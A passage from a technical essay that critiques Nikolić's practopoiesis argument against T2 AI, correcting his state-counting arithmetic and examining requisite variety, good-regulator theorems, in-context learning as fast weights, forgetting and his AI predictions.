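The figures already assume that the brain uses every synapse perfectly. Nikolić therefore concludes that no new algorithm or network architecture could bring a T2 system of reasonable size to human level. This is a resource limit, since a big enough T2 brain could reach that level. In *Practopoiesis* he had made the stronger claim that too few traverses hold a system back even if its variety is unlimited. A count of variety could not establish that, even if every figure were right.

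### Adding and multiplying

The main error is in the first step. A synapse that stores 4.6 bits has $2^{4.6}$, or about 24, distinguishable strengths. Nikolić's total of $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ is 24 times $10^{14}$, so he has added up the states of all the synapses. But the states of separate parts multiply. Two dice can land in 36 ways, not 12, and two synapses have 24 × 24 = 576 joint settings, not 48. For the whole brain the number is

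$$24^{10^{14}} \approx 10^{1.4 \times 10^{14}},$$

which has about 140 trillion digits. Just 14 synapses have $24^{14}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, joint settings, which is more than the number of five-word sentences.

Nikolić adds within a level but multiplies when he combines the two levels of a T3 brain. The T2 brain fails and the T3 brain succeeds only because of this difference. If he had added in both cases, the T3 brain would have had about $10^{12}$ states, fewer than the T2 brain, and if he had multiplied in both cases, both brains would have had enough states.

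Multiplying throughout also removes any advantage from having more levels. A memory of $B$ bits has $2^B$ states. If the brain divides it into two levels of $B_1$ and $B_2$ bits, the total is still $2^{B_1} \times 2^{B_2} = 2^{B_1 + B_2} = 2^B$.

The figure of 15 million kilograms comes from the same mistake. Nikolić says that variety "grows linearly with the number of components" and concludes that ten million times as many states require ten million times as much brain. Six more synapses would be enough, because they would multiply the number of states by $24^6$, or about 190 million.

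A fair objection to this correction is that if H.M. cannot learn, his synapses stay as they are, and his brain is in only one of those configurations. The enormous number is a count of the brains he might have had, not of the responses his actual brain can give. As he listens to a sentence, the set of neurons that are firing changes. If each of $10^{11}$ neurons can be active or silent, there are $2^{10^{11}}$ patterns, or about $10^{3 \times 10^{10}}$. Because real neurons influence one another, far fewer patterns are usable, but 61 independent neurons would be enough to give every five-word sentence its own pattern.

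### The smaller figures

Several of the other numbers are wrong too.

| Quantity | Nikolić's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits in terabytes | about 500 | about 58 |
| Possible contents of a memory for 1,000,000 letters | $10^{156}$ | about $10^{1{,}414{,}973}$ |
| States of that memory if only ten books can go into it | 10 million | 10 |
| Three objects of 10,000 kinds, each with 10,000 appearances | $10^{48}$ | $10^{24}$ |
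| Four such objects | $10^{64}$ | $10^{32}$ |

A million letters from an alphabet of 26 can form $26^{1{,}000{,}000}$ texts. Nikolić's $10^{156}$ equals $1{,}000{,}000^{26}$, so he probably swapped the base and the exponent. For the objects, he raised the number of combinations to the fourth power, but he should have multiplied it by 10,000 for each object. If an object can be any of 10,000 kinds and have any of 10,000 appearances, there are $10^8$ possibilities for one object and $(10^8)^3 = 10^{24}$ for three.

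Even with the visual figures corrected, the T2 brain in Nikolić's own count has too few states, since its $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ states are fewer than the $10^{24}$ needed. The T3 brain also fails by his own standard, because its $10^{22}$ states fall short of both $10^{24}$ and the $10^{48}$ that he thought vision required. He deliberately chose low figures for the T3 brain's two levels, and he could raise them. If each level had the full $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ states, the T3 brain would have about $6 \times 10^{30}$, enough for three objects at the corrected figure but not for four.

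Nikolić meant the ten books to show how a limited learning mechanism limits the whole system. A device that can load only ten books can put the memory into only ten states. His figure of 10 million is the number of letters in those books, not the number of states. The count for the T3 brain also needs caution, because multiplying the numbers of states at its two levels gives only an upper bound. The brain would reach that bound only if every state of its long-term knowledge could occur with every state of the network.

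He also wrongly says that 15 million kilograms is more than the combined weight of the brains of everyone alive. It is the weight of ten million brains, and over seven billion people were alive in 2015.

### Memory as a list of templates

The shortage would be real if the brain needed a separate memory entry for every input. Nikolić suggests thinking of memory as a set of templates against which the brain matches each input, and he treats the number of templates as the number of situations the brain can handle. Such a memory is a lookup table, and its capacity does grow linearly with its size, as he says.

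On this premise, the T2 brain's memory falls even further short than he calculated. Identifying one of $2 \times 10^{18}$ sentences takes 61 bits, so the brain's $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits can hold about $7.5 \times 10^{12}$ templates. A full table of five-word sentences would need over 200,000 times as much memory as the brain has.

Nikolić's claim that most pairs of random sentences would sound the same to a T2 brain also depends on templates. It follows if all the sentences without a template get the same response. If the brain instead spread the sentences evenly over $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ states, about 770 sentences would share each state, but the chance that two random sentences shared a state would be 1 in 2.4 quadrillion.

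But a network does not need a template for each input. Suppose each of the 15,000 words has its own 14-digit binary number, so a five-word sentence takes 70 digits. A network that connects each of 70 input units to its own output unit can copy these digits, so its output is different for every sentence. Nikolić wrote that an artificial network with $10^{14}$ synapses could not give a different response to each five-word sentence, but this one does so with 70 connections and no training. In general, a network that copies $n$ bits needs $n$ connections and distinguishes $2^n$ inputs, whereas a lookup table would need $2^n$ entries.

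Nikolić wants to count only responses that draw on knowledge of the world, which excludes copying. The main question is whether such knowledge needs a separate entry for each situation, and sometimes it does. Given $N$ situations with two possible responses to each, there are $2^N$ ways to assign the responses. A memory of $B$ bits can represent at most $2^B$ of them, so some assignments need at least $N$ bits. A telephone directory is roughly like this, because no formula gives a person's number from their name.

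Addition is different because a child can learn one short procedure that works for all $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Language and vision are mostly like addition. Someone who knows what "red" and "car" mean, and how adjectives work, can understand "red car" without having stored the phrase. Nikolić's theory relies on the same fact, since his thermostat, which he classes as T1, uses one formula for every temperature.

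### What Ashby's law proves

In the 2015 calculation, Nikolić takes the law of requisite variety to mean that a controller must have at least as many states as the system it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* has similar wording, but W. Ross Ashby proved a narrower result.

Ashby presented the law through a game, which Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020) quotes. Two players look at a table of outcomes. D, the source of disturbance, picks a row. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the cell where the row and column meet contains the desired outcome.

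For example, D might be weather that cools a room by 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees, and R a heater that can warm it by either 1 or 3 degrees. The cells show how far the room ends up from its target temperature.

| Loss | Heater adds 1 | Heater adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0 | +2 |
| 2 degrees | −1 | +1 |
| 3 degrees | −2 | 0 |
| 4 degrees | −3 | −1 |

The heater does best by adding 1 degree for the two smaller losses and 3 degrees for the two larger ones. The room is then either on target or 1 degree too cold. No strategy can reduce this to a single outcome, because each column contains four different numbers. Each setting can therefore produce a given outcome for only one of the losses, and two settings can produce it for at most two of the four. A heater with four settings, adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees, could always hit the target.

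In general, if there are $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, and no outcome appears twice in a column, then R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below $r/c$. Taking logarithms gives the usual form,

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R,$$

where the terms are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. In the example, they are 1, 2 and 1 bits. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law with a theorem of Claude Shannon's on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

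The proof requires that no outcome appear twice in a column, meaning that the same response to two different disturbances must lead to different results. This condition often fails. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only move about at random, either more or less, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term, $K$, for buffering, which is any reduction in variety that happens without action by the regulator. Thick walls would buffer the room in this way.

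*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) went further and called the law a "limited tautology" that ignores a wide class of counterexamples. That criticism seems right about the loose version. The version with the table is a sound theorem, but anyone who applies it has to show that their problem meets the condition.

Nikolić does not show this for sentences. The law concerns the number of different responses, and a listener does not need $2 \times 10^{18}$ of them for $2 \times 10^{18}$ sentences, because the same puzzled look is enough for most of the random ones. A listener who has to repeat each sentence exactly does need a different response to each, but can build it from five words in succession. A vocabulary of 15,000 words allows $15{,}000^5$, or about $8 \times 10^{20}$, such sequences.

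A system can also have enough responses without knowing which one to choose. The cybernetician Francis Heylighen calls this point the Law of Requisite Knowledge. He argues that a system without knowledge would have to try its actions blindly, and that a greater variety of actions makes the choice harder.

### The good regulator theorem

Nikolić uses the good regulator theorem to argue from responses to memory. He argues that a regulator must be a good model of its system, and that the brain's memory limits how good a model it can be. But the theorem proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) does not support this step.

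"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" calls a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more scattered. The paper proves that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, with one response for each state of the system.

To see the proof with the heater, suppose it tosses a coin to choose its setting whenever the room loses 1 degree, so that the result is sometimes 0 and sometimes +2. The heater could lower the entropy by producing the more common of these two outcomes more often and the other less often, so tossing a coin is not optimal. If both settings led to the same outcome, the heater could always use one of them without changing the entropy. Repeating this for every state leaves a fixed rule.

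Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system. They admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. So the theorem does not cover "every good regulator", despite the paper's title. An optimal regulator in their sense also does not have to be good. A heater that held a room at exactly 40 degrees would be optimal because the temperature would have zero entropy, even though the room would be uncomfortable.

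Calling a fixed rule a "model" is also generous. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could assign the same action to every state, and would then be no evidence that the regulator contained information about its surroundings. *fixing the good regulator theorem*, on the Alignment Forum, reports 1,317 citations for the theorem's original paper but still asks where to find a good proof.

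A more basic problem for Nikolić's use of the theorem is that Conant and Ashby proved nothing about how much memory a model needs. The heater's best rule, which is to use the high setting for losses above 2 degrees, requires one stored number whether the weather can produce four different losses or four million.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a replacement theorem that does cover every good regulator, at least for systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some combination of states from which they never leave a chosen "good set", such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can then assign each state of the agent a belief, which is the set of all environment states that can occur with it. Virgo and colleagues proved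 that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, as a reasoning person's would.

The beliefs are partly the observer's, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has one state, no senses and a single action, yet it keeps the door open, so under the theorem it has a "model" of the door and everything that might push it. The theorem also covers a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and everything in between. Virgo and colleagues' result therefore sets no minimum on memory, since the doorstop needs none however complicated its environment is.

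### What capable agents must contain

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result by requiring the agent to do more than regulate. It must be able to pursue many different goals, each a sequence of steps. They show that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from such an agent's choices.

An experimenter can work out how often a sticky door opens when pushed by watching which goals a robot chooses. The robot can raise its left arm and then try to have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and try for more than $k$. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the robot raises its right arm when $k$ is well below 70 and its left arm when $k$ is well above. The experimenter can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which the robot switches. Doing the same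 for every action in every state gives the experimenter a world model, meaning a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then the error in each recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 when $n = 101$ and 0.0075 when $n = 10{,}001$. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next step don't need such a model.

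They tested the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The original proof required an agent that sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both requirements in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but the estimate is less accurate for agents that act at random, and for them $\delta$ must be below one half.

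This is a well-founded design limit because it applies to any agent, whatever its architecture or training, and specifies what the agent must have. But it contains no condition on the number of traverses. It also counts against the template premise. A complete model of the 20-state world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and a planning program could use them for every possible goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so there are soon too many for any memory to list.

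Richens and colleagues do draw a limit on strong AI that Nikolić might welcome: becoming generally capable in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to keep learning as it acts. That favours systems that keep adapting, but T2 systems also do that.

The term "world model" is also ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model. Conant and Ashby remarked in 1970 that one could make almost any claim true, including the one in their own paper's title, by adjusting the definitions. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying what the model must predict and how accurately.

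### The 2017 version

Nikolić published the argument again in a peer-reviewed journal, as *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence* (Nikolić, 2017). In the abstract, he describes the same calculation of variety and reaches the same conclusion. He adds that deep networks will not suffice "with fixed network architectures" and will need mechanisms that rapidly change those architectures. His website lists both versions with no correction, and lists a "Formal definition of practopoietic hierarchy" as still to come.

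A sound version of the argument would estimate how many bits of knowledge an adult life requires and compare that with the $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits in the synapses. Nikolić gives no such estimate. Even if the synapses held too few bits, a third traverse would not obviously help, because the brain must also store the knowledge that anapoiesis restores. A T3 system might still be better at switching quickly between tasks or at keeping old knowledge while it learns, but those advantages concern how a system uses its memory, which a count of states does not measure.

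## Deciding whether present AI falls under the limit

The count of brain states does not establish Nikolić's limit, but the limit could still be true for some other reason. It would then apply only to machines that lack a fast middle level of adaptation. Nikolić says in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* that present AI lacks this level and has only two others, the neural network and the learning algorithm that trains it.

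He does not discuss in-context learning there. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models do this routinely, and it looks much like the missing level.

### Tests from the theory

Nikolić wrote *Practopoiesis* before today's language models existed, but the paper gives enough detail to test whether one falls under the limit. A middle level of the kind he describes must meet four conditions.

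1. Position. It lies between slow learning and moment-to-moment activity. The level below builds it, and it shapes the activity above. Shielding must keep activity from writing directly into the levels below.
2. Feedback. It gets its own signal from the environment about whether its adjustments worked.
3. Store. It draws on a large body of knowledge that the system acquired through its own dealings with the world and can add to.
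4. Speed. It works faster than learning and more slowly than the firing of neurons. In people, Nikolić puts this between 100 milliseconds and a second or two. For a machine only the order can matter, since a faster chip would shorten all these times without changing how the system adapts.

The feedback condition is one reason Nikolić doubts that Hebbian learning can add a level by itself. Another is that a Hebbian rule may have no way to change when the world does. It will go on strengthening connections even when the animal would now do better by weakening them. He concludes that such a rule mainly adds variety, and that a T1 network with a fixed rule like this is still T1. This matters for AI because one of the standard formulas for learning from the input has a Hebbian form.

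### How a network learns from its input

Suppose someone types a few lines of an invented card game, in which red goes with green and blue goes with yellow, and then types "red". A language model can answer "green", although no one trained it on this game.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain how engineers can deliberately produce this ability in almost any network that handles sequences. They train the network on a long series of small tasks, in each of which it receives an input, makes a prediction, and gets the correct answer along with the next input. The training algorithm changes the weights to improve predictions across many tasks, so the weights come to hold a procedure for using earlier answers within a task. Engineers then freeze the weights, and the network can learn a new task of the same family just by reading examples. Researchers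 demonstrated this process, called metalearning or learning to learn, in a network in 2001, long before the term "in-context learning" was applied to it.

Ordinary text provides much the same training, because a language model predicts the next word and then receives the actual word. Irie and Gershman are therefore not surprised that these models learn in context.

Fast weights show what can change inside such a network while its trained weights stay fixed. They are temporary connection strengths that the network sets for itself as it processes an input. The trained weights, called slow weights, turn each input into three lists of numbers: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. In the simplest version, the network stores and reads as follows:

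$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t.$$

Here $W$ is the table of fast weights, which starts at zero, and $v k^{\top}$ is the table obtained by multiplying every number in $v$ by every number in $k$. Let the key for "red" be (1, 0) with value (2, 3), and the key for "blue" be (0, 1) with value (4, 1). After both pairs, the table is

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

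A query of (1, 0) now returns (2, 3), the value for red, and (0, 1) returns (4, 1).

The simple version copes badly with a change of rule. If red should now have the value (0, 5), adding the new pair makes the network return (2, 8), the sum of the old and new values. A better formula, called the delta rule, first looks up what the network already has under that key and writes only the difference:

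$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, the difference is (0, 5) − (2, 3) = (−2, 2), and a query for red then returns (0, 5). The value for blue stays the same. Irie and Gershman report that networks with the delta rule consistently outperform purely additive ones on tasks including language and video games.

Most large language models are transformers, which keep every key and value instead of adding them into one table. A transformer compares the query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving most weight to the closest matches. A function called softmax sharpens this weighting. Without it, a transformer's attention step would produce exactly the same output as the additive network above. Even with softmax, the keys and values still accumulate during use and determine how the model responds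 to the next word.

Fast weights can even carry out a learning algorithm. Irie and Gershman describe a set of slow weights, worked out by von Oswald and colleagues, that makes an additive network perform a step of gradient descent, the usual method for training AI. For example, suppose a model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a slope that starts at zero, and it gets two examples, in which 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 6. One step of gradient descent changes the slope by $\eta(3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 15\eta$, which is 3 if $\eta = 0.2$. The fast weights compute the same sum if the keys are the inputs and the values are the outputs, so both methods predict 12 for an input of 4. Von Oswald and colleagues designed these slow weights, so the construction proves that a network can contain a learning rule of this kind, but not that any particular chatbot uses one.

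### Spiking networks with adapting neurons

Bellec, Salaj and colleagues (2018) came closer to Nikolić's own mechanism, neural adaptation. In *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons*, they added adaptation to simulated networks whose neurons, like real ones, communicate by brief pulses. They wanted these networks to compute better.

One network had 180 ordinary neurons and 120 adapting ones. Each time an adapting neuron fired, its firing threshold rose by a fixed amount and then drifted back, over times ranging from a millisecond to a second. The network had to learn an unknown function of two numbers. The function was drawn at random from a family in which each function is defined by 40 parameters. The network received a pair of numbers, estimated the function's output, and received the correct output a step later.

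Bellec and colleagues first adjusted the network's connections over a few thousand rounds of training, with ten functions in each round. They then froze every connection and tested the network on functions that were not in its training. It usually approximated a new function well after 5 to 20 examples. Each example lasted 20 milliseconds, so this took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds of simulated time, about the pace that Nikolić requires. The network also predicted new functions much better than the best linear formula fitted to all 500 examples.

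Since the connections could not change, the network had to hold everything it learned about a new function in its firing and its thresholds. These formed a middle level that did roughly what anapoiesis is supposed to do. But the network's long-term knowledge was in the strengths of its synapses, whereas Nikolić predicts that brains keep such knowledge mainly elsewhere.

The experiment also gives little reason to think that adaptation is necessary. The network from 2001 had learned functions in a similar way without adapting neurons, and Bellec and colleagues note that the method also works in spiking networks that lack them. Adaptation did help in a speech-recognition test, where the error rate was 33.2 per cent with adapting neurons and 37 per cent with ordinary ones.

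### Applying the tests

In-context learning easily meets the speed requirement. It also sits in the right place, between the slow weights and the model's activity, because the slow weights produce the stored keys and values, which then shape that activity. Nothing in a conversation changes the slow weights, so the model's general knowledge is protected more completely than most brains can manage.

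Irie and Gershman describe the arrangement in similar terms, as an extra timescale for learning that ordinary networks lack. They suggest comparing the training of slow weights with evolution, and changes in fast weights with learning in the brain. They also speculate that fast weights correspond to AMPA receptors, which can change within seconds, and that slower NMDA receptors help to control those changes. Both kinds of receptor are themselves channels at synapses, whereas the metabotropic receptors that Nikolić favours in *Where is the mind within the brain?* act on separate channels. In both proposals, brains need something between activity and slow learning, but its location differs.

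Feedback is harder to judge. The delta rule corrects an error, but the network produces both the target value and the value it compares with it. The correction therefore reflects outside feedback only if the input contains some, for example the correct answer to a previous question, a user's "wrong", or an error message from a program the model has just run.

Nikolić could add that a model reading a fixed text cannot affect what comes next. *Practopoiesis* classes even a working processor as T0 if it does not close a loop with the environment to which the system adapts. But a model acting as an agent closes such a loop when it runs programs and reads the results. Nikolić's objection to Hebbian rules is also weaker here, because training has shaped the slow weights that determine what the network stores. The same pair of words can produce different keys and values after different instructions,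 so the network is not tied to one fixed response.

The store of knowledge is large, but Nikolić might object to where it came from, since he gave earlier networks no credit for rules they used in the card-sorting test if programmers had trained those rules in beforehand. The objection is weaker for language models, because engineers choose the training text and the learning algorithm but nobody specifies the rules that the model learns from the text. The more serious problem is that the store is fixed during use, so a model that learns a new card game in one conversation normally does not remember it in the next.

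In this respect, a language model resembles the patient H.M. Nikolić credited a T3 brain in that condition with two working traverses. An equally generous count would give a language model three during training and two afterwards.

Other parts of present AI have some of the required features.

| Mechanism | What changes | Reason to count it as a middle level | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Stored keys and values, or fast weights | Fast, and draws on a rich store | What it learns disappears with the input |
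| Gates | How much of a signal or memory gets through | Fast, and depends on the situation | Usually part of the network's activity, with no feedback of their own |
| Metalearning | Slow weights, during training | Creates the procedure for learning in context | Too slow to be the middle level itself |
| Test-time training | Some weights, during use | Learning continues after the main training | The signal may come only from the input, not from the results of actions |
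| Written memory | Notes that an agent saves and rereads | Lasts from one session to the next | The notes are passive, and activity writes to them directly |

An ordinary gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal or a memory. In the Mamba2 network, for instance, the input sets a factor $\lambda_t$ that shrinks the old fast weights before the network adds a new pair. If $\lambda_t = 0.5$, a stored value of (2, 3) becomes (1, 1.5). This lets the network drop information it no longer needs, but networks whose memory changes only by adding and shrinking fail at some simple tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Irie and Gershman report that networks with the delta rule can track this.

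In test-time training, designers specify an objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts part of the model to meet that objective as the input arrives. This method extends the idea of fast weights, since the model solves a small training problem before it answers.

Written memory addresses the problem of the frozen store, since an agent can note that a command failed and read the note the next day. Nikolić would class the file as T0, like a book, but the agent and its file together can do something that the agent alone cannot. In a related case, he puts most machines on the same level as their users, even though people make them, because people can also act without them. An agent can act without its notes too. Because it writes them directly, one mistaken note can mislead it for a long time, which shielding is supposed to prevent.

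### The argument from forgetting

Nikolić thinks two traverses are too few mainly because of catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knew. A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by its weights and adds the results. It has learned to answer 10 to the input (1, 0), with weights (10, 0). It must now learn to answer 1 to the input (0.6, 0.8), but it answers 6. The delta rule multiplies the error of −5 by the input and adds the result to the weights:

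$$(10, 0) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (7, -4).$$

The new output is right, since 7 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = 1. But the network now outputs 7 for the old input instead of 10. The two inputs overlap, so a correction for one also changes the output for the other.

The network has enough capacity for both examples, since weights of (10, −6.25) would give both answers correctly. It can reach these weights if the trainer alternates between the two examples. The error on the old example, measured after each round of training on the new one, falls from 3 to 1.08, then to 0.39, and keeps shrinking.

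Nikolić is wrong if he means that one set of weights can hold only one skill. His point that situations in real life do not come mixed together is fair for a hedgehog, but an engineer can keep old examples and mix them into later training. The argument does not rule out a T2 machine with such an engineer, or with a program that does the same job.

His argument is stronger when the same input calls for different responses in different situations. The hall with the thermostat, for example, needs more heat at 17 degrees when it is empty than when it is crowded. No fixed rule that uses only the present temperature can get both cases right. A fixed rule that also uses the last ten minutes of readings might, because a crowded hall warms up faster. In-context learning likewise includes the recent past in the input, so the model can change its behaviour without changing its weights or losing what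 they contain.

Memories formed during use can also interfere with one another. In the card example, the delta rule replaced red's old value with the new one, so the network could not have returned to the old rule unless it had stored that rule elsewhere. A transformer keeps both pairs if both fit within its maximum input length. Irie and Gershman report that transformers retrieve exact details much better, while fast-weight networks can process inputs of unlimited length with a fixed-size memory. Some designers therefore combine the two. The combination resembles a long-standing theory of the brain in which two memory systems divide work that neither could do alone.

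Irie and Gershman also point to work, including a 2025 study, that treats learning one task after another as a skill a network can acquire through metalearning. This is promising because the network would learn its own way to protect old knowledge, but it does not prevent forgetting in the slow weights of a large model when engineers train it further. Freezing the weights avoids the problem only by stopping the learning. Forgetting is a real weakness of present training methods, but it is weak evidence for a missing level, because the two-weight network shows that the order of the lessons alone can cause it.

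### Stateful gates

As a remedy, Nikolić proposes placing "stateful gates" between the network and its learning algorithm. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he says metabotropic receptors and the channels they control directly inspired the gates, which would rewire the network for a second or so. He expects them to make AI smaller, more economical, and better at continual learning, abstraction and coping with truly new situations, but he gives no measurements.

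The full design, which he calls AI-Kindergarten, would have up to four adaptive levels: the network, the gates, the learning mechanism, and another mechanism that gradually improves how the system learns. By contrast, he assigns only two levels to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

By November 2024, Nikolić had released demonstration code in which gated networks performed logical operations but could not yet learn. He could work out the gate settings for simple operations by hand, but larger networks would have to learn gradually, from easy tasks to hard ones, and the software to teach them this way did not exist. The code shows that such gates can run on a computer, but not whether they make a network learn better, which is the point in dispute.

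A direct test would be to take a network that Nikolić classes as T2, give one copy stateful gates and another an equal number of ordinary weights, and train both on the same changing tasks. If he is right, the gated copy should perform much better than the other as the situations become more varied. The test should also include a third copy with fast weights, to show whether his gates do anything that existing methods do not.

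### Guided Transfer Learning

Nikolić's company, Robots Go Mental, has measured the results of a different method. In *Guided Transfer Learning*, Nikolić et al. (2023) gave each weight in a network a guide value, a second number that determines how much the weight may change when the network learns a new task.

To find the guide values, engineers train copies of the network, called scouts, on many easy versions of the task. They record how far each weight moves. The blog article *Guided Transfer Learning and Learning How to Learn* gives the calculation for $N$ scouts as

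$$m_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_{\text{start},i} - w_{\text{final},i})^2.$$

The guide values are these averages scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the network later learns the real task, each change to a weight is multiplied by its guide value. A change of 0.1 becomes 0.056 for a weight with a guide value of 0.56, and only 0.001 for one with a guide value of 0.01. The scouts' results in effect give the network an inductive bias about which weights are worth changing.

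In the original experiment, Li, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it one example of each character from many alphabets. Their paper, *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently*, reports that the network was two to three times as accurate with guide values as with ordinary pre-training. The guided network still recognised only about a quarter of the characters.

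The blog article describes a smaller gain in a separate test with 100 characters, where guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

| Digit images used in pre-training | Guide values | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 16% |
| 1,000 | Yes | 20% |
| 60,000 | No | 21% |

With 1,900 test images, chance in the choice of images would typically shift these figures by about one percentage point, so the gain from 16 to 20 per cent is probably real, though retraining might give a somewhat different gap. The guide values nearly made up for having one-sixtieth of the data. The article explains this by describing the method as "really just a strong" regulariser, which stops the network from fitting accidental features of a few examples.

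Li and colleagues then applied the method to gene activity in mice. They pre-trained a model on over 400,000 samples, then trained it on only 12 mice to distinguish those that had been in space from those that had stayed on Earth. They report that it did notably better than the same model without pre-training. Pre-training alone could explain that difference, so the comparison provides little evidence about the guide values.

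None of this tests stateful gates. Nikolić places Guided Transfer Learning at the fourth level of his design, beneath the ordinary learning mechanism, and it has no effect once the network has finished learning. It also makes traverses harder to count. Scouting produces guide values, guided learning produces weights, and the weights produce behaviour. These look like three traverses, yet the network has no fast middle level and Nikolić would hardly say that it has a mind. The condition must therefore depend on the speed of the traverses and the knowledge they use, as well as their number.

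### Two readings, and the risk of relabelling

On one reading, large language models are already T3, or close to it. A training algorithm builds the slow weights, the slow weights build temporary knowledge from the input, and this knowledge guides the output. If so, Nikolić's limit does not apply to them. He could claim some credit for arguing in 2015 that a fast middle level would matter, since in-context learning has turned out to be one of the most useful things these models do. But he could no longer use the limit to argue that they must fail, or that the missing level has yet to be built.

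On the other reading, which Nikolić's own count of two levels implies, the models are T2, and in-context learning is only neural activity, even if it looks flexible. The limit then applies to present AI, but it could also be refuted. Nikolić wrote that a T3 system can "learn how to learn quickly" and presented this as an advantage over T2. The 2018 spiking networks learned new functions in under half a second while all their connections stayed fixed. If those networks were T2, a T2 system can do at least some of what he reserved for T3.

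The first reading fits his published tests better, at least for a model that acts and sees the results. Its middle level is fast, draws on a rich store and is in the right position, and it can receive feedback from outside. During use, the model lacks a working lower level that would turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge. This is a real gap, but stateful gates are meant to fill a different one.

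People may classify a model after they see its results, calling it T2 if it fails and finding a third traverse in it if it succeeds. The claim "Only T3 systems can reach human-level intelligence" would then be true whatever happened, because "T3" would mean "succeeds". The theory allows this because it does not specify how rich a store must be, how direct the feedback must be, or whether text counts as an environment.

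Nikolić's harder card-sorting test could help decide whether a present AI system falls under the limit. Before the test, the experimenters would publish their classification of each system. They would then teach each system an unfamiliar rule, replace it with other rules, and bring back the first rule a day later. On Nikolić's account, only a T3 system should recover it quickly. The experimenters would also repeat the test with the supposed middle level switched off, by clearing the model's recent input, withholding its notes or fixing its gates. If quick recovery disappeared each time, that would be good evidence that the task needs a middle level, and the experiment would also show which existing machines have one.

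## Comparing the theory's predictions with what AI has done

The harder card-sorting test would take some work to set up, but anyone can already check the predictions Nikolić made about machines between 2014 and 2017.

### The predictions

In May 2014, Nikolić wrote on the Singularity Weblog that, as far as he knew, no AI algorithm in use had more than two traverses. He thought such systems could be extremely fast and knowledgeable but would "remain comparably dull" beside a three-year-old girl or a domestic cat.

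Nikolić published his count of brain states in 2015. In the same paper, he gave three examples of what people did much better than machines because they combine what they sense with what they know: understanding visual scenes, understanding speech and playing Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

Nikolić made the most concrete predictions in *AI-Kindergarten*, in January 2016. He showed readers a picture made of a few simple shapes and asked whether they could see a car in it. He expected that any person could, but called an AI trained only on photographs of real cars "hopeless" at it. Similar pictures showed a truck and a train. He then asked readers to see the car as a table with two chairs, and called this change of perception "impossible if you are a machine". He also said that a child who had played with one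 toy car could recognise the car in the picture without seeing thousands of examples.

| Date | Prediction | Machines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | They stay dull beside a small child or a cat | Systems with two traverses, however fast |
| May 2015 | They cannot reach human-level intelligence | T2 systems of "reasonable" size |
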